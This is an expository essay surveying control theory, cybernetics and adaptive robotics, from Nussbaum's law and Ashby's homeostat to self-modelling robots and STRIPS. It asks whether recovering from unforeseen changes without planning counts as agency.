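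Francis and Wonham (1975) proved this pattern as a theorem in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*. A linear regulator that keeps a quantity on target even after small changes in the system's own parameters needs feedback from that quantity and, inside the feedback loop, a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and the target signal. For example, an integrator generates constants, and an oscillator generates a wave of one period. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) points out that the required copy is of the source of the disturbances. Knowledge of the room itself is used instead to keep the loop stable.

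Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives the reasoning in terms of sets and functions. An error-feedback controller receives outside input only when there is an error. During perfect regulation it receives none, yet its output must keep matching a changing disturbance. It can do this only if its internal state changes in the same pattern as the disturbance. Wonham compares such a controller to the riverboat pilot who taught Mark Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head.

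The condition about small parameter changes is essential. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* notes that a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly without containing any generator. The heater with an outdoor thermometer, a less trivial case, keeps the room at exactly 20 without an integrator, but only while the parameters of the heater and walls keep their original values. If the heater weakens to g = 0.5 on a 10-degree day, the room falls to 15.

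To cancel a disturbance exactly, then, a designer has to anticipate its form, though not its size or cause. But few purposes require exactness. *Funnel control* describes laws that only have to bring the error within a chosen tolerance and don't need a copy of the disturbance to do so. A proportional thermostat with a gain of 5.9 eventually holds a room within one degree of 20 however the outside temperature varies, as long as it stays within 60 degrees of 20 and the pump is strong enough. The designer has to know the limits of the outside temperature, but not when it will change within them.

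The principle also depends on what its proof treats as the environment. Wonham once called the environment in these proofs a "convenient fiction", a placeholder for whatever the controller has to compensate for. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) reports this remark and describes one assumption in a later derivation by Hepburn and Wonham as rather difficult to motivate. Wonham ends his 2018 note by saying that the principle represents only a primitive intelligence and leaves adaptation and learning open.

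### Laws that tune themselves

An adaptive controller can cope with parameters that its designer does not know. In the model-reference version, the designer writes down how the system ought to behave, and the controller adjusts its own gain until the system behaves that way. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, start from a simple law of this kind. Let x be the difference between the temperatures inside and outside, with x' = a·x + u, and suppose that the designer knows only a limit on the size of a. The desired behaviour is

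x_m' = −x_m + r

where r is a command signal. The controller compares the two through the error e = x − x_m, and uses

u = θ·x + r

θ' = −γ·x·e

where the positive number γ sets how fast it adapts. The ideal value of θ is θ* = −1 − a. In the heated room a is −0.1, so θ* is −0.9, which is the thermostat's gain with its sign changed. If the leak doubles, a becomes −0.2 and the ideal value moves to −0.8. With a steady command, the controller finds the new value without measuring the walls.

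To see why it works, subtract the desired behaviour from the real one, which gives e' = −e + (θ − θ*)x. Then consider the quantity

V = e²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ)

which combines the error with the mistake in θ. When V changes, the e' equation contributes −e² + (θ − θ*)x·e, and the adjustment rule contributes −(θ − θ*)x·e. These last terms cancel, so V' = −e². V can't rise, and it goes on falling until the error is gone.

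The proof relies on a lot of prior knowledge. The equation must have the right form, the output must act immediately and with a known sign, and nothing else may disturb the room. *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls similar assumptions the ideal case, in which the real system belongs to the set of models the designer considered.

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed how much the stability proofs of the time depended on assuming that the designer knew exactly how many stages of delay (roughly speaking) separate an action from its effect. They argued that every physical system has fast dynamics that its model leaves out, and that nobody can shield a system from all unknown disturbances, such as the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity.

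The instability comes from the adjustment rule, which multiplies the error by another signal and adds up the product over time. If both signals contain waves of the same frequency that rise and fall together, the product of those waves averages more than zero, so the total keeps growing and the gain grows with it. Eventually the gain is high enough to excite the fast dynamics that the model omits, and the system becomes unstable. A command signal at certain frequencies can start this process, as can a disturbance at any frequency, including a constant disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. In a note to the 1985 journal version, the editor introduced a commentary by Karl Åström and wrote that the paper had stirred discussion for years.

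A constant disturbance can do this slowly. *Funnel control* works through a case where the law is u = −k·x with k' = x², and a disturbance approaches a constant value of 3. The solution is

x = (1 + t)^(−1/3), k = 3[(1 + t)^(1/3) − 1]

After 7 hours the error is 0.5 and the gain is 3. After 999 hours the error has fallen to 0.1, but the gain is 27 and still rising. Someone who watched only the temperature would think the controller was doing well.

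One repair is to stop adapting while the error is within a tolerance. The adaptive controller in the heated room already does this, because it raises its gain only when the room is more than a degree too cold. Another repair, which *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes, confines the adjustable parameter to a fixed range. Hussain and colleagues proved that such a range keeps the whole system bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. But the designer has to choose the range from a prior limit on *a*. If the real system is unexpected enough to need a value outside that range, the parameter stops at the edge and the controller can't adapt any further.

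### Surviving crossed wires without a plan

All the laws so far assume that the designer knows which direction warms the room. In 1983 Morse, a control theorist, conjectured that no smooth adaptive law could stabilize every system of the form

x' = a·x + b·u

if b could have either sign. Nussbaum refuted the conjecture in the same year. A standard form of his law is

u = N(k)·x, k' = x², N(k) = k² cos k

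Here x is the error, the distance from the target. k never falls, and it rises faster when the error is large. As k rises, N(k) swings between positive and negative values, and each swing is larger than the last. The controller therefore pushes one way, then harder the other way, and stops changing once the error is gone.

*Funnel control* gives a short proof that the error always does go. The rate of change of x²/2 is x·x', which equals (a + b·N(k))x². Since x² is k', adding up the changes from the start, where x = x₀ and k = k₀, gives

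x²/2 = x₀²/2 + a(k − k₀) + b[F(k) − F(k₀)]

where F is the integral of N:

F(k) = k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k

F is close to k² near each peak of the sine and close to −k² near each trough, while the term with a in it grows only in proportion to k. If k grew without bound, the right-hand side would eventually become negative, whichever sign b had. But the left-hand side is half a square and can't be negative, so k must settle at a finite value. Because k adds up x² over time, that total is finite and the error shrinks to zero.

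Suppose that it is 20 degrees outside and someone has chilled the room to 18, so x starts at −2. With k starting at zero, the same law gives these results for the two pumps:

| | Pump heats (b = 1) | Pump cools (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error on the way | 2.1 degrees | 6.6 degrees |
| Final value of k | 2.55 | 5.98 |
| Final gain N(k) | −5.4 | 34 |
| Final temperature | 20 | 20 |

With the reversed pump, the controller happens to start in the right direction, then overshoots into the wrong one and cools the room to 13.4 degrees before its next swing warms it again. It has no model of the pump, does not compare courses of action, and stores only the number k. Because it changes only its own gain, it is at the second of the five levels of agency that Eslami and Yu distinguish, the same level as the controller that makes the fault worse.

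This controller would pass a test of agency that relies on a reversed heater. Kenton and colleagues argued that the thermostat is not an agent because its rule stays the same when the heater cools the room, but this controller does change how it responds to temperature. Anyone who thinks planning is what makes something an agent therefore needs a different test. Those who treat novelty as the mark of agency can correctly reply that the reversal isn't novel here, since Nussbaum designed the law for a control effect of unknown sign. But the law covers any cause of a reversed effect, including crossed wires, a valve fitted backwards and causes that nobody has yet thought of.

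Sometimes the controller does not have to adapt. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* constructs a device that responds to an order v with v·sin(ln(1 + |v|)), so its response changes direction repeatedly as the order gets larger. A prescribed feedback law with no adjustable parameters brings the system to its target, and so does the same law with its polarity reversed. The example is artificial, but it shows that a system can survive a reversal because of how the controlled device responds.

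### What Nussbaum's law does not survive

The reversed room recovers only because the pump in the calculation has no maximum output. The controller commands up to about 116 units, whereas the pump in the earlier examples could deliver at most 2. Funnel control also assumes no limit on the output a controller can command.

Each reversal also makes the next one harder to recover from. If someone uncrosses the wires after the recovery, k is still at 5.98 and the gain of 34 now pushes the wrong way. Even the smallest error then grows to about 11 degrees before N(k) changes sign. The proof above still applies after each reversal, provided no further one follows. If the effect of the input keeps varying, older results of this type hold only for a limited time, according to *Asymptotic Tracking Control of Uncertain MIMO Nonlinear Systems with Less Conservative Controllability* (2022). Newer functions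 in place of N can handle some of these cases.

A slow thermometer is enough to defeat the law. Psillakis (2014), in *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example*, starts from a result of Georgiou and Smith for a system with no leak, x' = b·u, in which the controller reads y instead of x:

y' = M(x − y)

Nussbaum's law tolerates crossed wires, but Georgiou and Smith showed that it diverges whenever M is greater than 1. It did so in Psillakis's simulation with M = 4, which in a perfectly insulated room would mean a thermometer that lags by a quarter of an hour. An ordinary proportional thermostat stays stable in that room at any positive value of M, but only if it is wired the right way round.

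In 2002 Ortega, Astolfi and Barabanov proposed a repair that makes the gain depend on the present error as well as the accumulated one:

z = y²/2 + λ∫y² dt

Their version, u = z cos(z)·y, handles an unknown sign and a short enough lag together, but it can fail in a system that would drift away from its target when left alone. Psillakis proved that u = z² cos(z)·y works there too, again if the lag is short enough. This is still fixed compensation, but for a wider class of systems. The mathematician Bengt Mårtensson went further in 1985. *Funnel control* reports his result that, for linear systems, the only information an adaptive law needs is the order of some controller that would work, roughly the number of values that controller has to store. In principle, one fixed law can therefore stabilize an enormous range of systems without a plan for any of them. But it may stabilize a system too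 late to be useful, for example if a room freezes before its temperature settles.

### Tables of prepared responses

A designer can store a separate response to each disturbance instead of finding one law that covers many. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, worked out how many responses a regulator needs. He described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance sets the row, the regulator selects a column based on that row, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome.

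Suppose that no outcome occurs twice in the same column. If the regulator always picks the same column, there are as many outcomes as disturbances. To keep the outcome constant, it has to move to a new column for every row, and when it has used every column it must accept a second outcome. With r rows and c columns, the number of outcomes can't be less than r/c. In logarithms,

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

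Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and brightness needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make every picture equally sharp and well exposed. Fewer responses are needed if the surroundings absorb some disturbances, as when thick walls keep a room equally warm at several outdoor temperatures. In a table with r disturbances as rows and c responses as columns, if an outcome can occur up to k times in one column, the minimum number of distinct outcomes falls from r/c to r/(kc).

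The law is a fact about arrangements in a table, so no invention can get around it, and it limits planners as much as thermostats. If the pump fails, a planner whose actions don't include using the door can't warm the room, however well it searches. But the law doesn't require responses to be worked out on the spot. The photographer, for example, can calculate each setting or read it off a card.

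Marcel Schoppers's *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987) proposes giving a robot a universal plan, which specifies an action for every situation the robot can distinguish. A planning program works out these actions beforehand, and the robot then only observes its surroundings and does what the plan prescribes. If a child knocks over the tower that the robot is building, the robot carries out the action for scattered blocks without needing to know what happened. The designers had to make sure the plan covered scattered blocks, but they didn't have to foresee what would scatter them.

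Fixed responses can handle countless events that no one foresaw, because different events can lead to the same listed situation. This helps less when the mechanism itself changes. A room at 16 degrees looks the same whether or not the pump's wires are crossed, so a table that the designers computed for a working pump prescribes heating in both cases. To respond correctly, the table must also distinguish a room that has been warming while the pump ran from one that has been cooling.

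Every such distinction makes the table larger. Matthew Ginsberg raised this objection in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989). If a robot distinguishes situations by 20 yes-or-no features, its table needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. With 40 features, it needs about 1.1 trillion. If the right action depends on the last ten observations of 20 features each, the table needs 2²⁰⁰ entries, a number with 61 digits.

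Ginsberg's objection is decisive against a table with a separate entry for each situation. But many tables can be described more briefly. The thermostat's law covers every temperature in one line, and a rule such as "if a block is in the way, move it" covers every block. Such tables are a tiny fraction of all possible tables. With 20 yes-or-no features and two possible actions, there are 2^1,048,576 different tables. Fewer than 2^1,000,000 of them can have a description shorter than a million bits, which is less than one in 2^48,576. But a designer does not want a random table, and useful responses usually have some pattern.

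The philosopher Ned Block used the unlimited table to argue against defining intelligence by behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who store every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Their machine answers each remark by finding a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and reading out the next line. It could pass a conversational test of that length, but Block argued that any intelligence in the answers would be the programmers'.

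The same machine could run the heated room. Suppose it records the temperature every hour, to the nearest degree between −10 and 30, and chooses its output from the last day's readings. Each of the 24 readings can take 41 values, so the table needs about 5 × 10³⁸ entries. If each entry took one silicon atom, the table would weigh about 24 billion tonnes. But if someone could build it and fill it with the orders a good planner would give, nobody could distinguish it from that planner by watching the room for a day. The machine would only be looking up entries, but it would recover from crossed wires and every other fault the planner could handle.

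Block's argument does not show that the table works without anticipation. The people who wrote the table had to choose a response to a night in which the room cooled while the pump ran, and to choose well they would have had to consider what might cause that. They did the planning in advance, and the table's behaviour alone does not reveal this.

### Frozen policies that remember

Training can compress such a table enough to fit on a computer. Engineers train a neural network to control a simulated machine, varying the masses, sizes, friction and delays in the simulation from run to run. The network has a memory, so its action can depend on what has happened so far in the run. After training, the engineers freeze its parameters. The rule that turns a history into an action is then as fixed as Block's table, although the contents of the memory keep changing.

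*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a neural network that moved the fingers of a robot hand while a separate, conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The network learned entirely in simulation, where an automatic procedure widened the range of random variations as the network improved. The physical hand solved the cube in 20 per cent of attempts from the hardest scrambles, which needed 26 face turns, and in 60 per cent of attempts from scrambles that needed 15.

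The experimenters then interfered in ways the training had not included. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still make most of the moves, though not as well as usual. These were demonstrations, and the success figures come from undisturbed attempts. There was also evidence that the memory mattered, because when the researchers erased it partway through simulated runs, the hand slowed down and then recovered its speed, as if it had to learn again how the cube behaved.

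Later work has gone beyond disturbing a single machine. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one network to move many randomly generated legged and wheeled robots. Its memory covers several attempts, so a fall in an early attempt can change how the robot moves in a later one. They report that the network controls robots it never trained on and copes with large changes in weight and failed motors. Someone watching only the robot in these cases would find it hard to say that its responses were fixed.

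Whether the glove was novel depends on how it is described. The simulation contained no gloves, but it varied friction and other physical properties, and a glove mainly changes how the fingers grip. Training may have included thousands of perturbations with similar effects. The same holds for a failed motor, which resembles a very weak one. Neither result shows that a frozen policy can handle a change whose effects are unlike anything in training.

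Suppose that a network controlling the heated room trains only on pumps with g between 0.5 and 1.5, and learns to judge a pump's strength from what happens in the first hour. With 10 degrees outside and an output of 1, a room that starts at 19 will be at about 18.6 after an hour with the weakest of those pumps, and at 17.2 with a reversed pump. If the network treats the lower reading as a sign of a very weak pump, it raises the output to 2 and cools the room faster. A network of the same size that also trained on negative values of g could learn to reverse its output instead. The two networks have the same ability to remember, and neither can change its parameters, so the difference comes from the pumps they were trained on.

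### Limits of principle and limits of size

For every fixed rule, there is some change that defeats it. An installer who knows a controller's rule can predict its next command and rewire the pump so that the command moves the room's temperature further from 20 degrees. A controller also has to respond the same way to two faults while they produce the same readings, and it can only take the actions available to it.

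These limits apply to planning as well as to fixed compensation. A planner's program is also a fixed rule that turns readings into orders, so the same installer can defeat it. It can't distinguish a weak heater from a cold day until some reading differs, and it can't open a door it has no means of opening. For any limited period and any limited precision, some table of fixed responses reproduces everything a given planner would do. Fixed responses can therefore, in principle, handle disturbances that nobody anticipated.

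Size makes more of a difference, because a heating system can't hold a table of 5 × 10³⁸ entries, whereas the planner's equation and list of actions fit on a page and can produce the same orders when needed. If a small machine copes with a wide variety of changes, it can't be working from a separate entry for each. But small size alone isn't evidence of planning, because Nussbaum's law involves no planning and also takes up only a single line.

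A short rule can't go beyond the pattern that makes it short. Nussbaum's law handles any sign and any strength of the pump because a single number describes them both. It can't help when the pump is dead, since no value of k opens a door, and a slow thermometer can make it dangerous. Recovery from crossed wires is therefore weak evidence against fixed compensation, even if nobody foresaw the crossed wires. Fixed compensation would be much harder to defend as an explanation if one small machine recovered from crossed wires, a dead pump and a slow thermometer, when its builders had provided for none of them and each needed a different repair.

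## Surviving novelty by trial and error, without a plan

A machine can recover from several unrelated faults without predicting anything, if it keeps changing its own settings until the trouble stops. Ashby (1952) described such a machine, the homeostat, in *Design for a Brain*. Ashby, a psychiatrist, wanted to explain how a brain could be purely mechanical and still learn to behave well, as a kitten learns to settle at a comfortable distance from a fire after first blundering up to it.

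### The homeostat

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's angle sets the current its unit sends to the other three, and the currents from those three turn the magnet. Each connection has a polarity and a strength. With some combinations of these settings, the magnets return to the centre after a push, but with others they move further away, as the temperature in the heated room did after the installer crossed the wires.

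To survive, an animal has to keep certain quantities, such as its body temperature, within limits. Ashby called these essential variables. In the homeostat, they are the angles of the magnets, with a limit at about 45 degrees. When a magnet passes the limit, a relay moves a switch in that unit to the next of 25 positions, each with different settings, and keeps moving it every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within the limit. Ashby took the settings from a published table of random numbers. The four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. He called a system ultrastable if it rejects unstable settings in this way and keeps the first stable ones it reaches.

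In one experiment, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung past its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second, and the switch reached a setting that reversed the effect of the second on the first. This cancelled the change, although no part of the machine had identified the connection he had altered.

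He also tried complications that he thought of only after the machine was finished. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together, which made the system unstable. The switches moved until they reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings depended on it.

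By Ashby's own account, the fibre was novel. The homeostat has a list of prepared settings, but nobody matched any of them to a particular fault. The installer who patched the thermostat against crossed wires, by contrast, had to know about that fault. Ashby still had to decide which quantities mattered, what their limits were and what range of settings to provide. He estimated that a designer has to specify about six things for an ultrastable system, even one with a thousand variables. An ordinary linear system of that size needs at least a thousand correct adjustments.

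*Mortal Computation* (2023) says that the homeostat has an internal model of control, though the parts that do the selecting have no understanding. The homeostat may have a model in Conant and Ashby's weak sense, in which any fixed mapping from states to actions counts as one. But it cannot predict what a setting will do before the switch reaches it, so it does not plan.

### A thermostat with a stepping switch

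The same idea works in the heated room. Suppose the thermostat has a switch with 25 gains, drawn at random between −2 and 2. When the room leaves the range from 17 to 23 degrees, the switch moves to the next gain, and it moves again every half hour until the room is back in range. If someone crosses the wires, the old gain of 0.9 cools the room from 19 degrees to 17 in about 48 minutes. If the next gain is 0.5, which still pushes the wrong way, the room falls to 15.8 over the next half hour. If the gain after that is −0.9, the room warms past 17 just before the half hour is up, so the switch stops and the room settles at 19.

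If the switch had waited only ten minutes at each gain, it would have abandoned the gain of −0.9 when the room was just short of 17 degrees. Ashby recognized this timing problem in the homeostat. A system has to keep each setting long enough for a good one to take effect, but not so long that a bad one does serious damage.

Suppose that each position of the switch also opens or shuts the door to the warm adjoining room. If the pump fails, any position that opens the door brings the room to 20 degrees. The switch also still finds a gain that works when the thermometer lags by a quarter of an hour, a delay that defeated Nussbaum's law. One small machine can therefore survive crossed wires, a failed pump and a slow thermometer, although nobody gave it a repair for any of them. It does need a setting that opens the door to survive the pump failure. The machine follows a rule fixed in advance,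 but the rule only determines when it tries something else.

### What blind search costs

If each trial independently has the same chance p of success, the first success comes at trial n with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the average number of trials is 1/p. In the heated room, about 44 per cent of gains between −2 and 2 keep a reversed room above 17 degrees, so a switch that picks gains at random from that range needs 2.3 trials on average.

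The search time rises quickly when one setting has to work in many environments. Ashby supposed that a setting had one chance in ten of working in any one environment, and that a system took a second on average to find one that did. Finding a setting that works in three such environments would then take 100 seconds, and finding one that works in twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries. The homeostat can't avoid this by adapting to the environments one at a time, because it doesn't keep its earlier settings. If it adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it has to search again.

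Ashby proposed dividing the problem. He imagined a system of a thousand parts, each with a 50% chance of becoming stable in any given second, and compared three ways they could all become stable.

| How the parts become stable | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its setting | 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes |
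| Independently, each keeping its setting | About 11 seconds until the last one succeeds |

(His printed times for the last two are shorter, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but the comparison still holds.) The time saved depends on each part keeping a good setting while the others go on searching, which they can do only if they don't disturb one another much. A learner driver who can barely steer mounts the pavement when she changes gear, and part of learning to drive is making the two skills independent.

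Another way to save trials is to put them in a good order. Ashby quotes the biologist Herbert Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When Jennings sent a cloud of carmine grains towards it, the animal usually bent aside first, then briefly reversed the water current made by its cilia, then contracted into its tube. If the carmine kept coming, it broke loose and swam away. The first responses disrupt the animal little, whereas contracting stops it from feeding and leaving means building a new tube. The animal also kept some record of what had failed, because once it had begun to contract, it contracted at once when the grains returned instead of repeating the earlier steps.

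### Robots with their eyes swapped

Ezequiel Di Paolo applied ultrastability to simulated robots in 2000. Each robot had a light sensor on either side and a small neural network that drove it towards lamps. He produced the networks by artificial evolution, selecting those that approached the light and kept their neurons' activity within limits (Di Paolo 2006, *A framework for adaptive behaviour*). Any neuron whose activity went too high or too low began to change its own connections. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened during the robots' evolution. Network activity became unstable, the connections started to change, and eventually the robot approached the light again. The psychologist J. G. Taylor had studied the same kind of recovery in people who wore spectacles that distorted their view.

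The neurons react only to their own activity and have no information about whether the robot is reaching the lamp. A network could in principle stabilize while the robot drove away from every light. The recovery presumably depended on evolution having selected networks whose activity was stable while the robot approached a light.

Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, built a version with three neurons and swapped its sensors every 250 seconds for 15,000 seconds. Over 10,000 runs, the robot's score with swapped sensors started near zero and rose steadily for about 10,000 seconds, or twenty periods of reversed vision. After that, it could approach the light with its sensors in either arrangement, and its neurons stayed within their limits when the sensors were swapped. Unlike the homeostat,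 the robot did not lose its old adaptation when it acquired a new one. Santos and colleagues concluded that a system that has acquired two ways of behaving can switch between them without becoming unstable.

But they included swapped sensors in the evolution, rewarding robots for failing with them early in life and succeeding later, so they were selecting for the ability to adapt to exactly this fault. The swap was therefore new to the robot but not to its ancestors, whereas in Di Paolo's experiment it was new to both.

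### Flatworms in barium and yeast on the wrong sugar

Barium chloride blocks potassium channels in cell membranes, and flatworms placed in it lose their heads. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019) report that headless worms left in fresh barium chloride solution grew new heads that tolerated it. Flatworms probably encountered little barium during their evolution, but it may affect them in some of the same ways as stresses they did encounter, just as putting a rubber glove on a robot hand has effects similar to a change in friction.

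Two studies agree that the worms recover, but how the worms find their response is still in dispute. Emmons-Bell and colleagues found more activity in the gene for an ion channel called TRPMa in the new heads, and suggested that the extra channels helped. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* argues that they had not separated the effects of barium from the changes that accompany any regrowth. Compared with worms that had regrown in plain water, the barium-treated worms in its experiment had less activity in genes for transporting chloride and calcium. That experiment also sampled whole worms, while Emmons-Bell and colleagues sampled heads.

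The worms probably don't try patterns of gene activity at random, because there are too many possible patterns. If tolerance required one particular pattern across just 40 genes, each either on or off, a worm that tried one pattern a minute would need about two million years to try them all. Either the worm's existing stress responses already cover most of what barium does, or its cells solve the problem in parts.

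Yeast is a clearer case of novelty because the experimenters created the fault themselves. Yeast needs histidine to grow, and it needs the gene *HIS3* to make histidine. Erez Braun's group replaced the gene's normal controls with those that yeast uses to digest galactose, a sugar. Glucose switches these controls off, so cells moved to a medium with glucose and no histidine shut down a gene they needed to survive. *A Model of Epigenetic Inheritance Accounts for Unexpected Adaptation to Unforeseen Challenges* reports that growth stopped and the population collapsed, then recovered.

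*Collective Dynamics of Gene Expression in Cell Populations* reports that the yeast adapted within about ten generations and passed the adapted state on for hundreds more. The cells could not have used another pathway to do the work of *HIS3*, because yeast has none, according to *Cellular Plasticity Enables Adaptation to Unforeseen Cell-Cycle Rewiring Challenges*.

Braun's group reports that the yeast did not adapt through selection of a few surviving mutants. The speed of the recovery gives this some support. A mutant multiplies about a thousandfold in ten generations, so if only one cell in a million had carried a helpful mutation, its descendants could not have rebuilt the population in that time. Another explanation is the epigenetic model, in which cells inherit changes in gene activity without changes in their DNA sequence. The model reproduces the collapse and recovery of the yeast,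 and of bacteria that had to live on biphenyl, a toxic carbon source. But a good fit to population curves doesn't show what happens inside a cell, and so far nobody has found anything in yeast that compares possible responses before trying them.

### Robots that limp home

Two robots that recover from damage do make predictions. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that was not told the shape of its own body. It moved, recorded its sensor readings, and generated several candidate models of its body that would explain them. It then chose a next movement for which the models predicted different results. After several rounds, it used the best model to search for a way of walking. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait. It was re-planning with a repaired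 model, and most of its failures happened in simulation, where they did no harm.

*Robots that Can Adapt like Animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that learned to walk again after damage without diagnosing what was wrong. Before any damage, a computer simulated the robot and produced a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each. After an injury, the robot tried a gait with a high predicted speed. If the gait was slower than predicted, the robot lowered its estimates for that gait and similar ones, then tried the gait that now looked best. After each of five injuries, including a missing leg, it found a way to walk in less than two minutes. The robot still relied on a prediction of how well each gait would perform before trying it.

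| System | Change | How it finds a response | Does it predict results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Reversed connection, glass fibre | Steps through random settings | No |
| Light-seeking robot | Swapped sensors | Neurons change their connections while their activity is out of range | No |
| Flatworm | Barium chloride | Unknown | No evidence of it |
| Yeast | Essential gene under foreign control | Unknown, possibly inherited changes in gene activity | No evidence of it |
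| Four-legged robot | Missing part of a leg | Infers its new shape and searches for a gait in simulation | Yes |
| Six-legged robot | Damaged or missing legs | Real trials, guided by a map of the undamaged robot | Yes, but only the performance of each gait |

### Agents, or too easy a test

Anyone who treats survival of novelty as the mark of agency must either accept that the homeostat, the flatworm and the yeast are agents or admit that the test is too broad.

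*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) partly takes the first option. It describes an ultrastable system as reorganizing itself to preserve its own norms, which connects Ashby's work with theories that treat purpose as intrinsic to living things. That description is plausible for a fungus, which dies if it fails to keep certain quantities within limits. It is less plausible for the homeostat, because Ashby chose the 45-degree limit and the machine is not harmed when a magnet passes it.

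Keeping the limits fixed also matters. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends an ultrastable design for AI systems that use language models to carry out long tasks, but in this design the slower loop revises the limits. Ashby kept them fixed during a search and treated moving them as a change of goal. A thermostat that could revise its own limits might end its search by changing them to allow a room at 10 degrees, and an observer would have to decide whether this counted as adapting or as abandoning the original goal.

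The second option looks stronger when the search is blind. In Ashby's definition of trial and error, each new trial is no better than the last and has no special relation to it. Recovery then shows only that the system had a workable response available and survived long enough to reach it. Someone could do equally well by flicking the homeostat's switches with their eyes shut and stopping when the magnets came to rest, and it would be odd to call the switches an agent on that basis.

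The number of trials distinguishes the cases better. A system that regularly succeeds in far fewer than 1/p trials must have used some information about which responses were likely to work. The six-legged robot got this information from the simulation of its undamaged body. But such information can also come from evolution, as with the order of *Stentor*'s responses, so a short search doesn't prove that a system plans.

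### When the first failure is fatal

A defender of planning can reply that trial and error fails when the first wrong response is fatal, and that in such cases a system has to work out the right one beforehand. Ashby conceded most of this. He imagined connecting the homeostat to a relay that would release a powerful spring as soon as the magnets reached some arbitrary position, and the spring would drag them away from the centre. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position. He wrote that its method is "essentially useless" against sudden lethal changes. He added that animals often fail in the same way, which is why a hunting cat stays inconspicuous until the last moment and why people who poison vermin make sure that the first dose kills.

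But most dangers give some warning, and an ultrastable system can use it. Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without causing death, and in what sense it is essential if it can. Ashby's answer was that the limits that trigger a search must be narrower than the lethal ones. Pain gives this kind of early warning. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel it. As a small child she broke her arm without complaint, and her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

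How many errors a system can survive depends on the gap between the two limits. Suppose a plant in the heated room dies below 17 degrees and the stepping switch now acts at 18. If the wires are crossed and the first new gain is 0.5, half an hour at that setting cools the room from 18 degrees to 17.0, so the plant survives one bad trial but would not survive a second.

A planner does better here, but not always. Suppose it is holding the room at 20 degrees with an output of 1 when someone crosses the wires. After a quarter of an hour the thermometer reads 19.5, lower than the planner predicted. If it also has an outdoor thermometer, it can infer that the pump is cooling, reverse the output and save the plant. Without one, it can't distinguish crossed wires from a sudden frost of 10 degrees below zero, because both would cool the room at the same rate. If it assumes a frost, it raises the output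 and kills the plant sooner. If crossed wires destroyed the pump as soon as it started, the planner couldn't detect the fault in time with either thermometer.

Systems that don't plan can also succeed at the first attempt, as the heater with an outdoor thermometer does on its first cold night. Animals spit out strychnine the first time they taste it because it is intensely bitter, but they have no such defence against a tasteless poison. A test in which failure is fatal must therefore use a change that no reflex or fixed law already covers, and give the system some clue from which it could work out the danger.

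Whether a change is fatal also depends on what counts as the system. Many yeast cells died in the collapse, but the population survived, and a flatworm survives losing its head because the rest of its body can grow another. The defender's reply is strongest when a single system acts once and nothing remains to try again. Even then, a machine that picks at random between heating and cooling will survive half the reversed pumps it meets, so a tester needs many different fatal changes and can use each only once on a given system.

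## Where planners fail when the world changes

When the first mistake is fatal, a planner has an advantage only while its model still describes the world well enough. Planners deal with surprises by comparing each result with the prediction, updating the recorded state or the model when they differ, and searching for a new plan. Many re-planning systems update the recorded state well but update the model badly or not at all.

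### A robot with a wrong map

In the early 1970s, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute moved between rooms and pushed boxes, following plans made by a program called STRIPS. STRIPS described each action by its preconditions and by which statements the action makes true or false. For example, the robot can go through a door only if it is in one of the rooms that the door connects, and afterwards it is in the other.

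*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the program that carried out these plans. For each point in a plan, the program works out which statements must be true for the remaining steps to succeed. Before every move, it checks these sets, starting from the end of the plan. If the last set is true, the task is finished. Otherwise, it carries out the step that follows the latest true set. It therefore skips steps that have become unnecessary and repeats steps that failed. If none of the sets is true, STRIPS searches for a new plan, which may need only a step or two to rejoin the old one.

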